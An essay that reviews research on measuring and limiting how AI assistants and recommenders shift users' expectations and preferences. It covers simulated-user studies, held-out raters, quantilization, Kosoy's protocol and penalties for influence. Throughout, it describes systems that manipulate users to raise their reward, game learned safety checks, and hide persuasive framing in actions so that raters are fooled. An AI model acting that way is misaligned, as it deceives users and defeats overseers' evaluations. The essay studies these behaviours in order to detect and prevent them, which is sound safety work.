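Analysts are less independent than most users. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who want to please a company's managers give guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justify. Their forecasts become less accurate, but their banks are more likely to win the company's business. Some of the fall in a forecast may therefore be a favour to managers rather than a change in what the analyst believes. Users who state credences to an evaluator have little reason to do an assistant such a favour, although some may want to seem agreeable.

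Companies and assistants also have different incentives. A company benefits from a small positive surprise, so it wants expectations slightly below the result. An assistant rewarded for low surprise does best when the user expects exactly what it is about to do. An excess of earnings one cent above forecast can reveal that companies are guiding forecasts down, but an evaluator can't look for a similar pattern with an assistant. A user whose expectations the assistant has successfully shaped will look just like a well-informed user.

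Matsumoto's model used a figure that every company reports four times a year, so it could start from last year's value. Few users book the same trip every quarter, so a model that predicts an individual user's expectations has less history and will probably leave larger residuals, which an evaluator could again mistake for influence.

A developer can also withhold an assistant's message from a random half of users. Accounting researchers have no such option, because nobody can order a random half of companies to stay silent before their results. The residual method is therefore mainly useful for old conversations, where it is too late to randomise. Even then, an evaluator should first look for an event in the user's case comparable to the warehouse fire, such as an email from the employer cutting the travel budget.

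## Simulated users who never met the system

The model of analysts' forecasts had to predict one number per quarter. An AI system that people use every day may change their expectations a little each time, so estimating what they would have expected without it requires a model of how a person changes over many interactions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model for recommenders, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show someone. The paper uses it to estimate how people's preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

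The model measures what people like, not what they expect, but an evaluator could apply the same steps to expectations.

### A recommender with a reason to change its users

A recommender trained for long-run engagement can increase its reward by finding items that suit its users or by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues built a small simulated world in which shifting preferences increases the recommender's reward.

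In this world, a user's preferences and an item's content are both directions on a circle. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Users start out near 130°. At each step the recommender offers a selection of content, and the user chooses something from it. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to

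(share of the selection) × e^(β × value),

where β sets how closely choices follow preferences. The researchers set β to 1 for users at 80° and 4 for users at 270°. Suppose a user can choose between equal amounts of perfectly matching and exactly opposite content. A user at 80° picks the matching content about 7 times as often as the opposite, and a user at 270° picks it about 3,000 times as often. Users at 270° are far more predictable, so a recommender gets more engagement if it can move people there.

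It can move them because the simulated users adapt. They expect future selections to look like recent ones, and their preferences drift towards whatever those selections would satisfy.

### Learning preferences from choices

A real company can see what it offered and what users chose, but not their preferences. The researchers gave their user model the same limited view. It is a small neural network, trained on records of ten steps each, and it works as follows:

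1. The network reads a user's past selections and choices and outputs probabilities for the user's current preferences.
2. The choice formula converts those probabilities, together with the next selection, into a prediction of what the user will choose.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that users really made more probable.

Nobody tells the network what any user prefers. It learns to infer preferences because good guesses about them lead to good predictions of choices.

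The method assumes that the researchers know the choice formula. When they gave the network a somewhat wrong formula, its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, but larger errors in the formula made the estimates worse. A deeper problem is that different preferences can lead to the same choices, and then no amount of choice data can distinguish them.

To predict what would happen under a new recommender, the researchers run the network in a loop. They give it a user's history, let the new recommender make a selection, draw a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, add both to the history, and repeat. After many such runs, they average the preferences at each step. No real user has to interact with the new recommender, so a company could run this test before release.

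### Two baselines and a distance

Carroll and colleagues compare the resulting preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, held fixed. The other is how the user's preferences would have developed under a recommender that selects content at random. They call these changes natural preference shifts. They would have liked to know how preferences develop in someone who can see all the content and choose freely. Random selection is a rough substitute, but it removes the recommender's own aims.

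Let x be the item the user chose at some step, u the user's preferences at that step under the recommender, and b the baseline preferences at the same step. Writing x·u for the value of the item under preferences u, the distance is

D = the sum over all steps of the average of (x·u − x·b).

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270° and the user picks an item at 270°. The item's value is 1 under the new preferences and −0.77 under the initial ones, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If random recommendations would have moved the preferences to 80°, the item's value under that baseline is −0.98 and the step adds 1.98.

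The expectation part of a fall in surprise has the same structure, but holds the assistant's action fixed instead of the user's chosen items.

### Higher engagement with changed users

In the main experiments, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using the true rules that govern the simulated users. The short-sighted recommenders considered only the next choice, and the long-run ones considered the whole sequence. The penalised ones were trained to score well on all three measures in the table, weighted equally. Each score is the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

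| Recommender | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By the random-recommender baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at engagement would choose the unpenalised long-run recommender, which scored 7.49. Its users were satisfied with what they chose, but the same items scored slightly below zero by the preferences users started with, and lower still by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines. Training a recommender to be short-sighted wasn't enough to prevent the shift. It still scored far better by the preferences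 it had induced than by the initial ones.

For the penalised long-run recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so the recommended items matched users' initial preferences better than their later ones. Unlike an ordinary distance, this one can be negative, so large shifts in opposite directions could cancel in the average. An evaluator should also look at the distances for individual users.

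The researchers simulated all the users and deliberately built a world where manipulating them would benefit the recommender. The results show that the measures can detect a large shift, but not how much real recommenders shift real people.

### What the learned model missed

A company wouldn't know the true rules, so the researchers also scored the long-run recommenders with the learned user model.

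| | No penalty: true | No penalty: learned model | Penalty: true | Penalty: learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By induced preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| By the random-recommender baseline | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The learned model rated the unpenalised recommender too highly, but still ranked it well below the penalised one. This ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between the two.

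It isn't enough to measure the size of the shift. The model's largest error, about 3 points, was in the random-recommender baseline, which can't be observed. Measured from that baseline, the unpenalised recommender's true distance is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58. The learned model's estimate is 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, about two fifths of the true shift.

The ranking wasn't perfect either. The researchers trained another penalised recommender entirely inside the learned model. In that model, it scored slightly higher than the one trained on the true rules (15.15 against 14.87), but its actual score was slightly lower (15.52 against 16.05). This is a mild case of a system scoring better than it should on the measure it was trained against.

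### The same steps for expectations

To measure expectations, an evaluator would replace selections with the assistant's messages and actions, and choices with credences that some users stated before the assistant acted. The network would learn to predict a user's next credences from everything that had happened so far. The evaluator wouldn't need a choice formula, because people can state their credences directly.

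The evaluator would then run the loop with and without the assistant's messages, and score the assistant's actual actions both ways. If a is the action at some step, q the user's expectation with the messages and q0 the baseline expectation, the expectation part of the whole task is

the sum over all steps of [S(a, q0) − S(a, q)].

In the earlier example of a non-refundable room charged to a personal card, the two steps together had 5 bits of surprise. If the assistant's messages raise the probability of each step to 1/2, the total falls to 2 bits. The expectation part is then 3 bits, 2 from the room and 1 from the card.

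The evaluator has to decide what the simulated user sees in the run without messages. In the recommender study, baseline users see none of the recommender's selections. But an assistant's past actions also change what people expect. Someone who has watched it book ten non-refundable rooms will expect an eleventh without any persuasion. Deleting the messages but keeping the actions isolates the effect of framing. Deleting both measures the assistant's whole effect on expectations, which is also worth knowing, but it would be unfair to call all of that effect expectation-shaping.

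### Influence relative to doing nothing

Expectations change even when an assistant does nothing, because people read the news, talk to colleagues and take trips. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines influence by comparing an AI system with one that always takes a "no-operation" action. The comparison covers everything that affects how a person evaluates the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's natural evolution is the probability distribution over how these factors would develop under the inactive system. A system influences the person if it changes that distribution.

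The hotel booking shows why this can give a different result from the initial baseline. In each row below, the user gave the non-refundable room a probability of 1/8 at the start of the week.

| What the user would have learned anyway | Credence on Friday without the assistant | Credence on Friday with it | Expectation part, initial baseline | Expectation part, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
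| Nothing relevant | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Refundable rooms now cost more | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Refundable rooms now cost less | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

In the bottom row, the assistant kept the user from lowering their expectation when prices changed. The initial baseline can't detect this because the user's credence stayed the same.

Inaction is hard to define in practice, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. If the assistant had stayed silent, the user might have searched the web, phoned the travel desk or asked a rival assistant that also praises non-refundable rates, and each of these gives a different baseline. A random recommender has the same problem because its selections reflect the catalogue. If most of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, users will develop their "natural" preferences while seeing mostly gossip. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution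 about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to define.

Either baseline can also be a bad target. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a patient's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. A system that must leave the natural evolution of preferences unchanged can't teach anyone anything, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. These objections matter less if the evaluator uses the baseline only to measure influence. A good tutor should score high on influence, and the neutral briefing can then help separate what the tutor taught from how the tutor presented it.

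### When every user has already met the system

A company's user model learns from records that usually come from people who have used its product. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues point out that earlier recommenders may already have pushed those people's preferences to extremes. Running the model forward from today would miss that effect, because the preferences it starts from already reflect it.

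The proposed method uses two networks. The first infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, and the second simulates how those preferences would have developed from the beginning under a different recommender. The training data contains no real examples of these alternative histories, so the networks learn from histories that did happen. The estimates of initial preferences were nearly as good as possible, but the simulated alternative histories were somewhat less accurate than the other predictions.

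The training data also made the task easier than it would be for most companies. In half of the records, the recommender had offered the same selection as the random baseline 80% of the time. The network was therefore trained on many users in nearly the condition it later had to simulate.

Suppose a booking assistant has sent its message about non-refundable rates to every customer since it launched. Two user models both correctly predict that customers who read the message assign the non-refundable room a probability of 1/2. For customers who haven't read it, one model predicts 1/8 and the other predicts 1/2. No record can show which is right, and both models would pass the usual test on held-out conversations. Whether the measured expectation-shaping is 2 bits or zero would depend on how the chosen model extrapolates.

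A customer who read the message on an earlier trip has still been exposed to it, even if it is deleted from the current conversation. Such customers are like blinded assessors who have learned which treatment was given, and counting them as unexposed makes the framing's effect look smaller than it is.

The best remedy is to withhold the message from a random group of new customers, starting on their first day. The group has to stay unexposed for the whole period the evaluator wants to measure, so measuring the effect of a year of messages requires withholding them for a year. A company that didn't plan for this may still have surveys from before the launch to compare against, although prices and habits will have changed since then.

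### Language models in the role of the user

A large language model seems able to stand in for an evaluator who never saw the assistant's framing, since most of its training text was written by people who had never used that assistant. Developers already use language models to simulate users when they test and train assistants. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared these simulated users with real ones.

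The largest test of behaviour is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers of an airline or a shop, with the same customer-service agent and the same 165 tasks. They measured how closely the simulators resembled people on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

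| | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Messages that were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |

The simulated customers volunteered information and rarely got angry, which made the agent's job easier. GPT-5.1 also rated real people's conversations more generously than those people did. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. If simulated raters are this agreeable, they may approve an action that real held-out raters would reject, and their answers will look like those of users the assistant has persuaded.

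Results also depend on which model plays the user and which people it represents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model simulating the user, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For American users, success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of task difficulty. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

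Some of the 15.1 points may be regression to the mean. The researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs and then compared those same runs with real users, so tasks that had failed in all five runs were likely to go better next time with any user. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the difference between dialect groups, because both were compared with the same simulated runs.

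*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It used 909 conversations on maths tutoring and document writing, and gave simulated users profiles with details such as a person's background and message style. The simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. That is useful for ranking assistants, but the correlation would be the same if the simulator added a point to every score, so it can't show whether the simulated ratings are too high overall.

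Simulated users are useful for studying expectation-shaping to the extent that they respond to messages as people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that used language models in place of human participants. In two large sets of experiments, 156 in one and 70 in the other, the effects in simulated and real participants were correlated, at roughly 0.5 in one set and 0.85 in the other. But the simulated effects were too large. In the set of 156, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. An evaluator who simulated both groups could easily find expectation-shaping where there was none.

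None of these studies asked simulated users for credences about an assistant's next action, so how well they would do is unknown. Newer language models may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably better simulators. A prompt that told a model how real customers behave lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

### A simulator that shares the assistant's framing

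Suppose the assistant tells users that seasoned travellers never pay extra for a refundable room, repeating a claim that was common in its training text. A simulated user built on the same model, or on one with similar training, has absorbed the same claim, so it will find the non-refundable booking unsurprising without having read the message. The evaluator will then find little difference between exposed users and the baseline, because the baseline already contains the framing.

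Telling a simulated user that it has never heard of something doesn't reliably keep the model's knowledge from affecting its answers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told simulated people that they had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. The researchers tested two of the models with 96 direct questions each, and the simulated people never claimed to know the item. In a separate experiment with five models, the researchers compared ratings of real items and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". Real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, even though the simulated people were supposed to know neither.

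Real people who had never heard of psyllium might also prefer it to psyllyer, even if only because "husk" is a familiar word. Lee and colleagues therefore say that a human comparison is still necessary. But familiar-sounding names can't easily explain why household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts.

The gap between simulated and real users is larger when a model is told to simulate someone with limited knowledge. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real students answered 69% of questions correctly, while six language models told to act like fifth-graders scored between 96% and 99%.

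*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how language models playing the user default to acting like assistants, writing long, polite turns full of explanations. A simulated traveller that tends to supply reasons for an action may persuade itself to accept the booking.

Using a simulator from a different company should reduce the overlap, and some evidence supports keeping the simulator separate from training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that testing assistants on simulators they hadn't been trained with reproduced a gap that also appeared with real people. But different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the answers with real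 surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so agreement among several simulators is weak evidence that they are right.

Some shared errors cancel when an evaluator subtracts one simulated group from another. In Zerhoudi's study, 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it disappeared from comparisons between countries. Suppose an assistant's action carries 1 bit of surprise for real users who saw its message and 3 bits for real raters who didn't. A simulator that makes every action half a bit less surprising gives 0.5 and 2.5, and the difference is still 2 bits. But if the simulator already reflects the assistant's framing, it might give 1 bit with the message and 1.5 without it, which shrinks the difference to 0.5 bits. Subtraction can't remove this error because it affects only the group that didn't see the message. These studies make shared framing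 plausible, but none of them measured it directly.

### Correcting the simulator with real raters

A small sample of real held-out raters can correct the simulator's average. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain the method, called prediction-powered inference. The corrected average is

(average prediction over all cases) + (average of real answer minus prediction over the sampled cases).

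Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 conversations in which the assistant sent its message, and exposed users averaged 1 bit of surprise. The simulator predicts an average of 1.5 bits without the message. The evaluator picks 200 of the conversations at random and shows the actions, without the message, to real held-out raters. The raters average 2.9 bits, while the simulator's predictions for the same 200 cases average 1.6, so the correction is 1.3 bits. Adding it to the simulator's overall average of 1.5 gives an unexposed average of 2.8 bits, and subtracting the exposed users' 1 bit leaves an expectation part of 1.8 bits. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 0.5 bits.

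The correction works even if the simulator shares the assistant's framing, because the raters reveal how far off its predictions are. But most of the estimate's precision then comes from the raters. If a well-scaled simulator can predict a share R² of the variation in real answers, the corrected estimate from n real raters is about as precise as one from n/(1 − R²) raters alone. With an R² of 0.1, 200 raters are equivalent to 222. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 survey questions about opinions and health, and the best language models increased the effective sample by less than 3% on average. Statistical models trained on earlier survey answers increased it by about 7% to 12%. Those predictions used only facts such as age, education and income, so a simulator that has read the whole conversation might do better.

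The method requires the 200 cases to represent all 10,000. A correction learned from hotel bookings is of little use for deleted files. Zerhoudi tested a similar correction by measuring the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracting it from their answers for the other five. The typical error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. When Zerhoudi instead subtracted errors measured on unrelated questions, the typical error rose to 24.6 points.

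Like the raters' own answers, the corrected figure describes similar users on average, not any particular user.

Evaluators with few raters may want to save them for the hardest cases. Disagreement among simulators is a reasonable way to find these, at least for comparisons between groups. In Zerhoudi's data, 63.7% of the comparisons with a clear verdict were wrong by more than ten percentage points, and setting aside the 20% with the most disagreement reduced this to 54.8%. But a correction calculated only from disputed cases will be wrong for the rest, and simulators that have all absorbed the same framing may not disagree. Some raters should therefore always get cases picked at random.

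## Optimising an assistant against the user's reports

Comparing users with raters or simulators reveals expectation-shaping only after it has happened. A developer could also limit an AI's influence before it acts, which matters most if training rewards the AI for what users report. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of research notes, lists several protocols for aligning AI, including one from 2021 based on the Hippocratic principle. Under this principle, an AI shouldn't leave things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had acted alone.

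### No worse than the user alone

Kosoy argues for the principle by comparing running a Hippocratic AI now with spending more time thinking about other designs. The owner would do that thinking alone, so the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good as thinking longer, as far as the owner can tell.

The formal condition is

average over possible worlds of max(0, V_alone − V_AI) ≤ ε.

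V_alone is the value, in the user's own judgement, of what the user would achieve alone in a given world. V_AI is the value of what happens with the AI, and ε is a small allowance. Taking the maximum with zero prevents the AI from offsetting a loss in one world with a gain in another. Suppose the AI considers two worlds equally likely, and would raise the user's chance of success by 10 percentage points in one and lower it by 4 in the other. The user gains 3 points on average, but the average loss is 2 points when the gain is counted as zero, so the AI violates the principle if ε is 1 point.

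The user acting alone serves as a baseline, much like the inactive system Carroll and colleagues used to define influence. But the principle permits influence that does no harm, and it measures harm by the user's beliefs, so an AI that can change those beliefs might seem to satisfy the principle while making things worse.

### Reports that may be corrupted

Kosoy's protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, handles this by counting manipulation of the user as failure. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains the steps:

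1. The user and the AI share one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or lets the user act.
2. The user regularly reports a timeline, meaning the chances of having succeeded or failed by various times if the AI gave no more help. For the next hour, these might be 0.01% for success, 0.01% for failure and 99.98% for still working.
3. At first the AI mostly watches, learning what the user tends to do and how each action changes later reports.
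4. Once it can predict both well enough, the AI takes over for a short stretch. It picks from things the user might have done anyway, favouring those that should lead to the most hopeful report.
5. The user reports again, and the AI decides whether to take over for another stretch.

Corruption means something has manipulated the user into a false report or tampered with the channel that carries it. An AI that maximised the next report would seek out corruption, because a deluded user may report better odds than a well-informed one. The protocol therefore restricts the AI to actions the user might have taken anyway.

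### Sampling from the user's better options

The restriction is a form of quantilization, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each is. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction.

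Suppose a user has an hour to look for a hotel. The table lists what the user might do, starting with the action that would produce the most hopeful report.

| Action | Probability if the user acts alone | Probability if the AI samples from the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hotel chain's sales brochure | 1% | 5% |
| Compare cancellation terms | 9% | 45% |
| Ask a colleague who has stayed nearby | 10% | 50% |
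| Anything else | 80% | 0% |

Opening the brochure is the corrupting action because it makes the user more optimistic but worse at choosing. An AI that maximised the user's report would open it every time, while the quantilizer opens it 5% of the time.

The same limit applies to any list of actions. Let D(a) be the probability that the user alone would take action a, and let f be the fraction the AI samples from. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by f, so that they add up to one again. If the cut-off falls partway through an action, that action gets only the probability left over. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies

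Q(a) ≤ D(a)/f

for every action, a result that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. Adding this up over all the corrupting actions gives

probability of corruption with the AI ≤ p/f,

where p is the probability of corruption if the user acts alone. With p = 1% and f = 1/5, the bound is 5%. Nobody has to know which actions are corrupting, and this is the method's great advantage over any check that has to recognise manipulation.

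*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* reaches the same figure with random draws. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of failing within the next hour. The AI draws five samples of what the user might do in that hour and picks the one it expects to lead to the best report. The chance that any of the five is corrupting is at most 5 × 1% = 5%.

The number of draws has to stay small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit by sampling depends on how common it is in the base distribution and how many draws the system makes. An exploit that makes up 1% of the distribution has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent draws, and a 99% chance in 500.

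Whether a 5% risk of corruption is worth taking depends on how much the AI's choice helps the other 95% of the time. Suppose the user alone would eventually succeed 40% of the time, and a good choice this hour would raise that to 50%. Even if corruption always ends in failure, letting the AI choose gives a chance of success of at least 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%. If a good choice would raise the chance only to 42%, letting the AI choose could reduce it to 39.9%, which is below the user's 40%, so the AI should let the user act.

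### Why the protocol needs a timeline

An early explanation of the protocol applied the 99% figure to the user's chance of eventual success. Kosoy pointed out that people usually want AI's help with hard tasks, so this chance is low. If a user expects to fail 60% of the time, the bound is 60% divided by one fifth, or 300%, which rules out nothing. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* later corrects this by using the chance of not failing within the next hour. Someone with a very hard problem may expect to fail in the end but will probably still be working on it in an hour.

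A commenter on Kosoy's proposal objected that the guarantee gets much weaker when the AI quantilizes repeatedly. If the AI sees further ahead than the user, it could steer towards a distant goal through steps that each look like something the user might do. The worry is reasonable, because sampling once from the top fifth makes an action at most five times as likely, but ten such samples in a row can make a particular sequence almost ten million times as likely.

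Kosoy replied that the AI judges each stretch only by the user's report at the end of it, so it doesn't plan a sequence of stretches towards a distant goal. The commenter accepted this but added that the approach relies heavily on the user's estimates.

The risks of separate stretches still add up. If each of ten stretches has a 5% chance of corruption, the chance of at least one corruption is about 40%. For a user acting alone at 1% per stretch, it is about 10%. The protocol is more convincing when the risk per stretch is tiny. For example, a user with a 0.01% risk each hour when acting alone would face a risk of at most 0.5% over ten hours of the AI's choices.

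The bound may also fail to cover gradual expectation-shaping, because it treats corruption as all or nothing. Suppose one stretch leaves the user with a slightly stronger preference for non-refundable rooms. The user is now more likely to choose them, so the base distribution for the AI's next sample has already shifted toward them. Fixing the base distribution at the user's original habits would prevent this drift, but the AI would then ignore anything the user had genuinely learned.

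### When the guarantee holds

According to *when to use quantilization*, no other strategy scores higher than quantilization under the same cap on how much more likely each action can become. If a strategy leaves a high-scoring action below the cap, it can improve its score by moving probability to that action from a lower-scoring one, until the top-scoring fraction of actions has reached the cap.

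But a good guarantee on the score is useful only if the score errs in the right direction. Carey shows that quantilization gives the best worst-case guarantee when the score may greatly overestimate an action's true value but can underestimate it only by a limited amount. Reports from deluded users fit this pattern. If the score can also greatly underestimate the true value, for instance because users are too pessimistic about excellent plans, this guarantee no longer holds.

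Carey got mixed results from training agents on faulty scores in three simulated tasks, including a hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three, and the robot leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than those agents in every task. Only one quantilizer, in the hopping task, did substantially better than plain imitation of human players, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

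The base distribution matters as much as the fraction. An assistant that writes messages could sample from what human travel agents write, though not from what its user would type. If 2% of the agents' messages would seriously mislead a customer, sampling from the best fifth raises this to at most 10%. If the agents work on commission and 30% of their messages would mislead, the bound is 150%, which offers no protection.

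Developers won't usually know these percentages, so they can't calculate a safe fraction. For a related protocol, Kosoy suggests starting with a cautious fraction and narrowing it only until the AI meets a performance goal. This relies on the intended solution being easier to find than an attack. To test that assumption, Kosoy would add a honeypot, a harmless goal that is harder to reach than the intended solution but easier than a real attack. For example, an AI forbidden to use the internet might get full marks for sending a harmless message to a particular address. If the message arrives, the developers learn that their security has failed, ideally before the AI finds a real attack.

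*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* expresses doubt that such proofs can avoid the hardest part of the problem. The protocol needs an AI that predicts consequences better than its user can, and such an AI may need to plan for itself, with goals its designers didn't intend. Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography, where a theorem protects against every attack its assumptions cover. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the assumptions about the AI's predictions still need separate support.

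### Limiting influence or detecting it

Quantilization protects users from manipulation that no rater would notice, and does so before any harm occurs. But the assistant gives up plans that are very unlikely under its base distribution, including brilliant ones. The bound also doesn't measure how much the assistant influenced a particular user.

Comparing exposed users with held-out raters leaves the assistant free to find unusual plans, and it measures the shift in expectations in bits. But the user may already have paid for a non-refundable room by the time the raters answer. The comparison also detects only influence that changes answers to the evaluator's questions.

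The two methods can be combined, because raters can estimate the percentage that quantilization needs. In the travel agents' case, an evaluator could show some people each agent's message and others a neutral briefing, then measure what share of the messages shift expectations by more than an agreed amount. Dividing that share by the quantilizer's fraction gives an upper limit on how often the assistant's messages would do the same.

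### Turning the gap into a penalty

A developer who can measure the gap between exposed users and held-out raters will be tempted to train the assistant to reduce it. Let U be the exposed user's surprise, and let H be the average surprise of held-out raters who received a neutral briefing. The gap H − U is the framing share. If the developer subtracts λ times the gap from a reward for low surprise, the reward becomes

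−U − λ(H − U) = −(1 − λ)U − λH.

In the hotel case, briefed raters gave the non-refundable room 2 bits of surprise and the refundable room about 0.7. Suppose a strong message can lower the user's surprise at the non-refundable booking to 0.1 bits, while an honest message leaves the user expecting what the briefed raters expect. Without a penalty, the manipulative option earns −0.1 and honestly booking a refundable room earns −0.7. With any λ above about 0.3, the honest option earns more. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations of a recommender, penalising a similar gap also kept users closer to their original preferences.

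At λ = 1, the user's surprise, U, drops out and the reward is −H, so the assistant gains nothing by changing what its user expects. Above 1, the coefficient of U is positive, so the assistant can increase its reward by misleading the user into expecting a different action. A developer who wants a large λ should therefore penalise only positive gaps.

The penalty removes one incentive but strengthens the assistant's incentive to lower the raters' surprise, whether or not its actions have improved.

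The problem gets worse if a model predicts the raters' answers, as would probably happen in training because asking people millions of times is impractical. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for outputs that pass a learned safety check but break the true constraint. The danger depends on how often a system produces such outputs and how highly they score on everything else. If manipulative messages that pass the check are rare but please users most, choosing the best of many approved messages will tend to pick them.

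Adding random noise to the choice reduces this effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a noisy way of selecting the best answer from many candidates, assuming that the measure's errors follow a normal distribution. If the noise is on the same scale as the errors, the average error in the assistant's favour levels off at one standard deviation as candidates are added, whereas without noise it keeps growing. However, the noise also means that the chosen answer outscores an ordinary one only about 76% of the time, instead of almost always.

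### Framing that moves into the action

Held-out raters don't read the assistant's message, but they do see its action. Training could move the framing into parts of the action they see, such as a booking note, a file name or a comparison table that leaves out the better hotels. Blinded assessors in clinical trials sometimes learn the treatment by accident, but here training rewards the assistant whenever these clues influence the raters.

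To detect expectation-shaping, an evaluator can show some raters everything the assistant produced and others only a plain description of what it did, written by someone else. If the first group averages 1.2 bits of surprise and the second averages 2, the assistant's output accounts for the 0.8-bit difference. Training the assistant on the second group's ratings would remove most of the reward for persuasive output.

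The defence requires a second group of raters and a reliable writer of plain descriptions. These descriptions also lose detail, and sometimes that detail is the action being judged. If a user asks for a comparison of hotels, a description that leaves out the table's emphasis may leave out what makes the table misleading. Someone has to set a rule for which features are part of the work and which serve to persuade the user of its merits, and training will favour features that the rule misclassifies.

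### A public that has already heard the message

If a popular assistant tells millions of people that seasoned travellers never pay for a refundable room, the idea will reach people who have never used the assistant. Suppose raters who never saw the message gave the non-refundable room a probability of 1/8 before launch, but give it 1/4 two years later because of what friends have told them. Their surprise falls from 3 bits to 2. If exposed users still give it 1/2, the measured effect falls from 2 bits to 1, although the assistant's total influence has grown. Public earnings guidance can distort the modelled forecast in a similar way.

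Training on single conversations gives an assistant little reason to shift public expectations on purpose, since one message barely affects them. Any drift would mostly be a side effect of repeating the same framing to everyone. An assistant that developers reward over months, or that writes articles as well as private replies, could gain more from shifting expectations deliberately.

Developers can keep the baseline free of the assistant's influence by recording people's expectations before deployment, though these answers go out of date and cover only the questions someone thought to ask. To separate the assistant's influence from other changes, evaluators could ask new raters the same questions each year, along with questions on topics the assistant never discusses. If answers change only on topics the assistant often discusses, the assistant is a plausible cause, though news about those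 topics, such as hotels, could produce the same pattern.

Another defence is to recruit raters who have never used the assistant. They also need to be new to the study, because someone who has judged a hundred of the assistant's bookings has learned what to expect from it. Such raters become harder to find as more people use the assistant. Eventually the only ones left may be people who avoid AI or rarely travel, and their expectations will differ from users' for reasons other than exposure to the assistant.

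### Matters on which raters have no expectations

A penalty based on raters' surprise can also push the assistant towards choices that raters know nothing about. Suppose a refundable room is available through four booking sites, one of which charges heavily for any change of date. Raters who know none of the sites give each a probability of 1/4, so choosing the bad one produces 2 bits of surprise, the same as any other. Raters who know its terms might give it 1/64, or 6 bits. The assistant can therefore make a booking that is expensive to change with 4 bits less surprise when raters don't know the site's terms.

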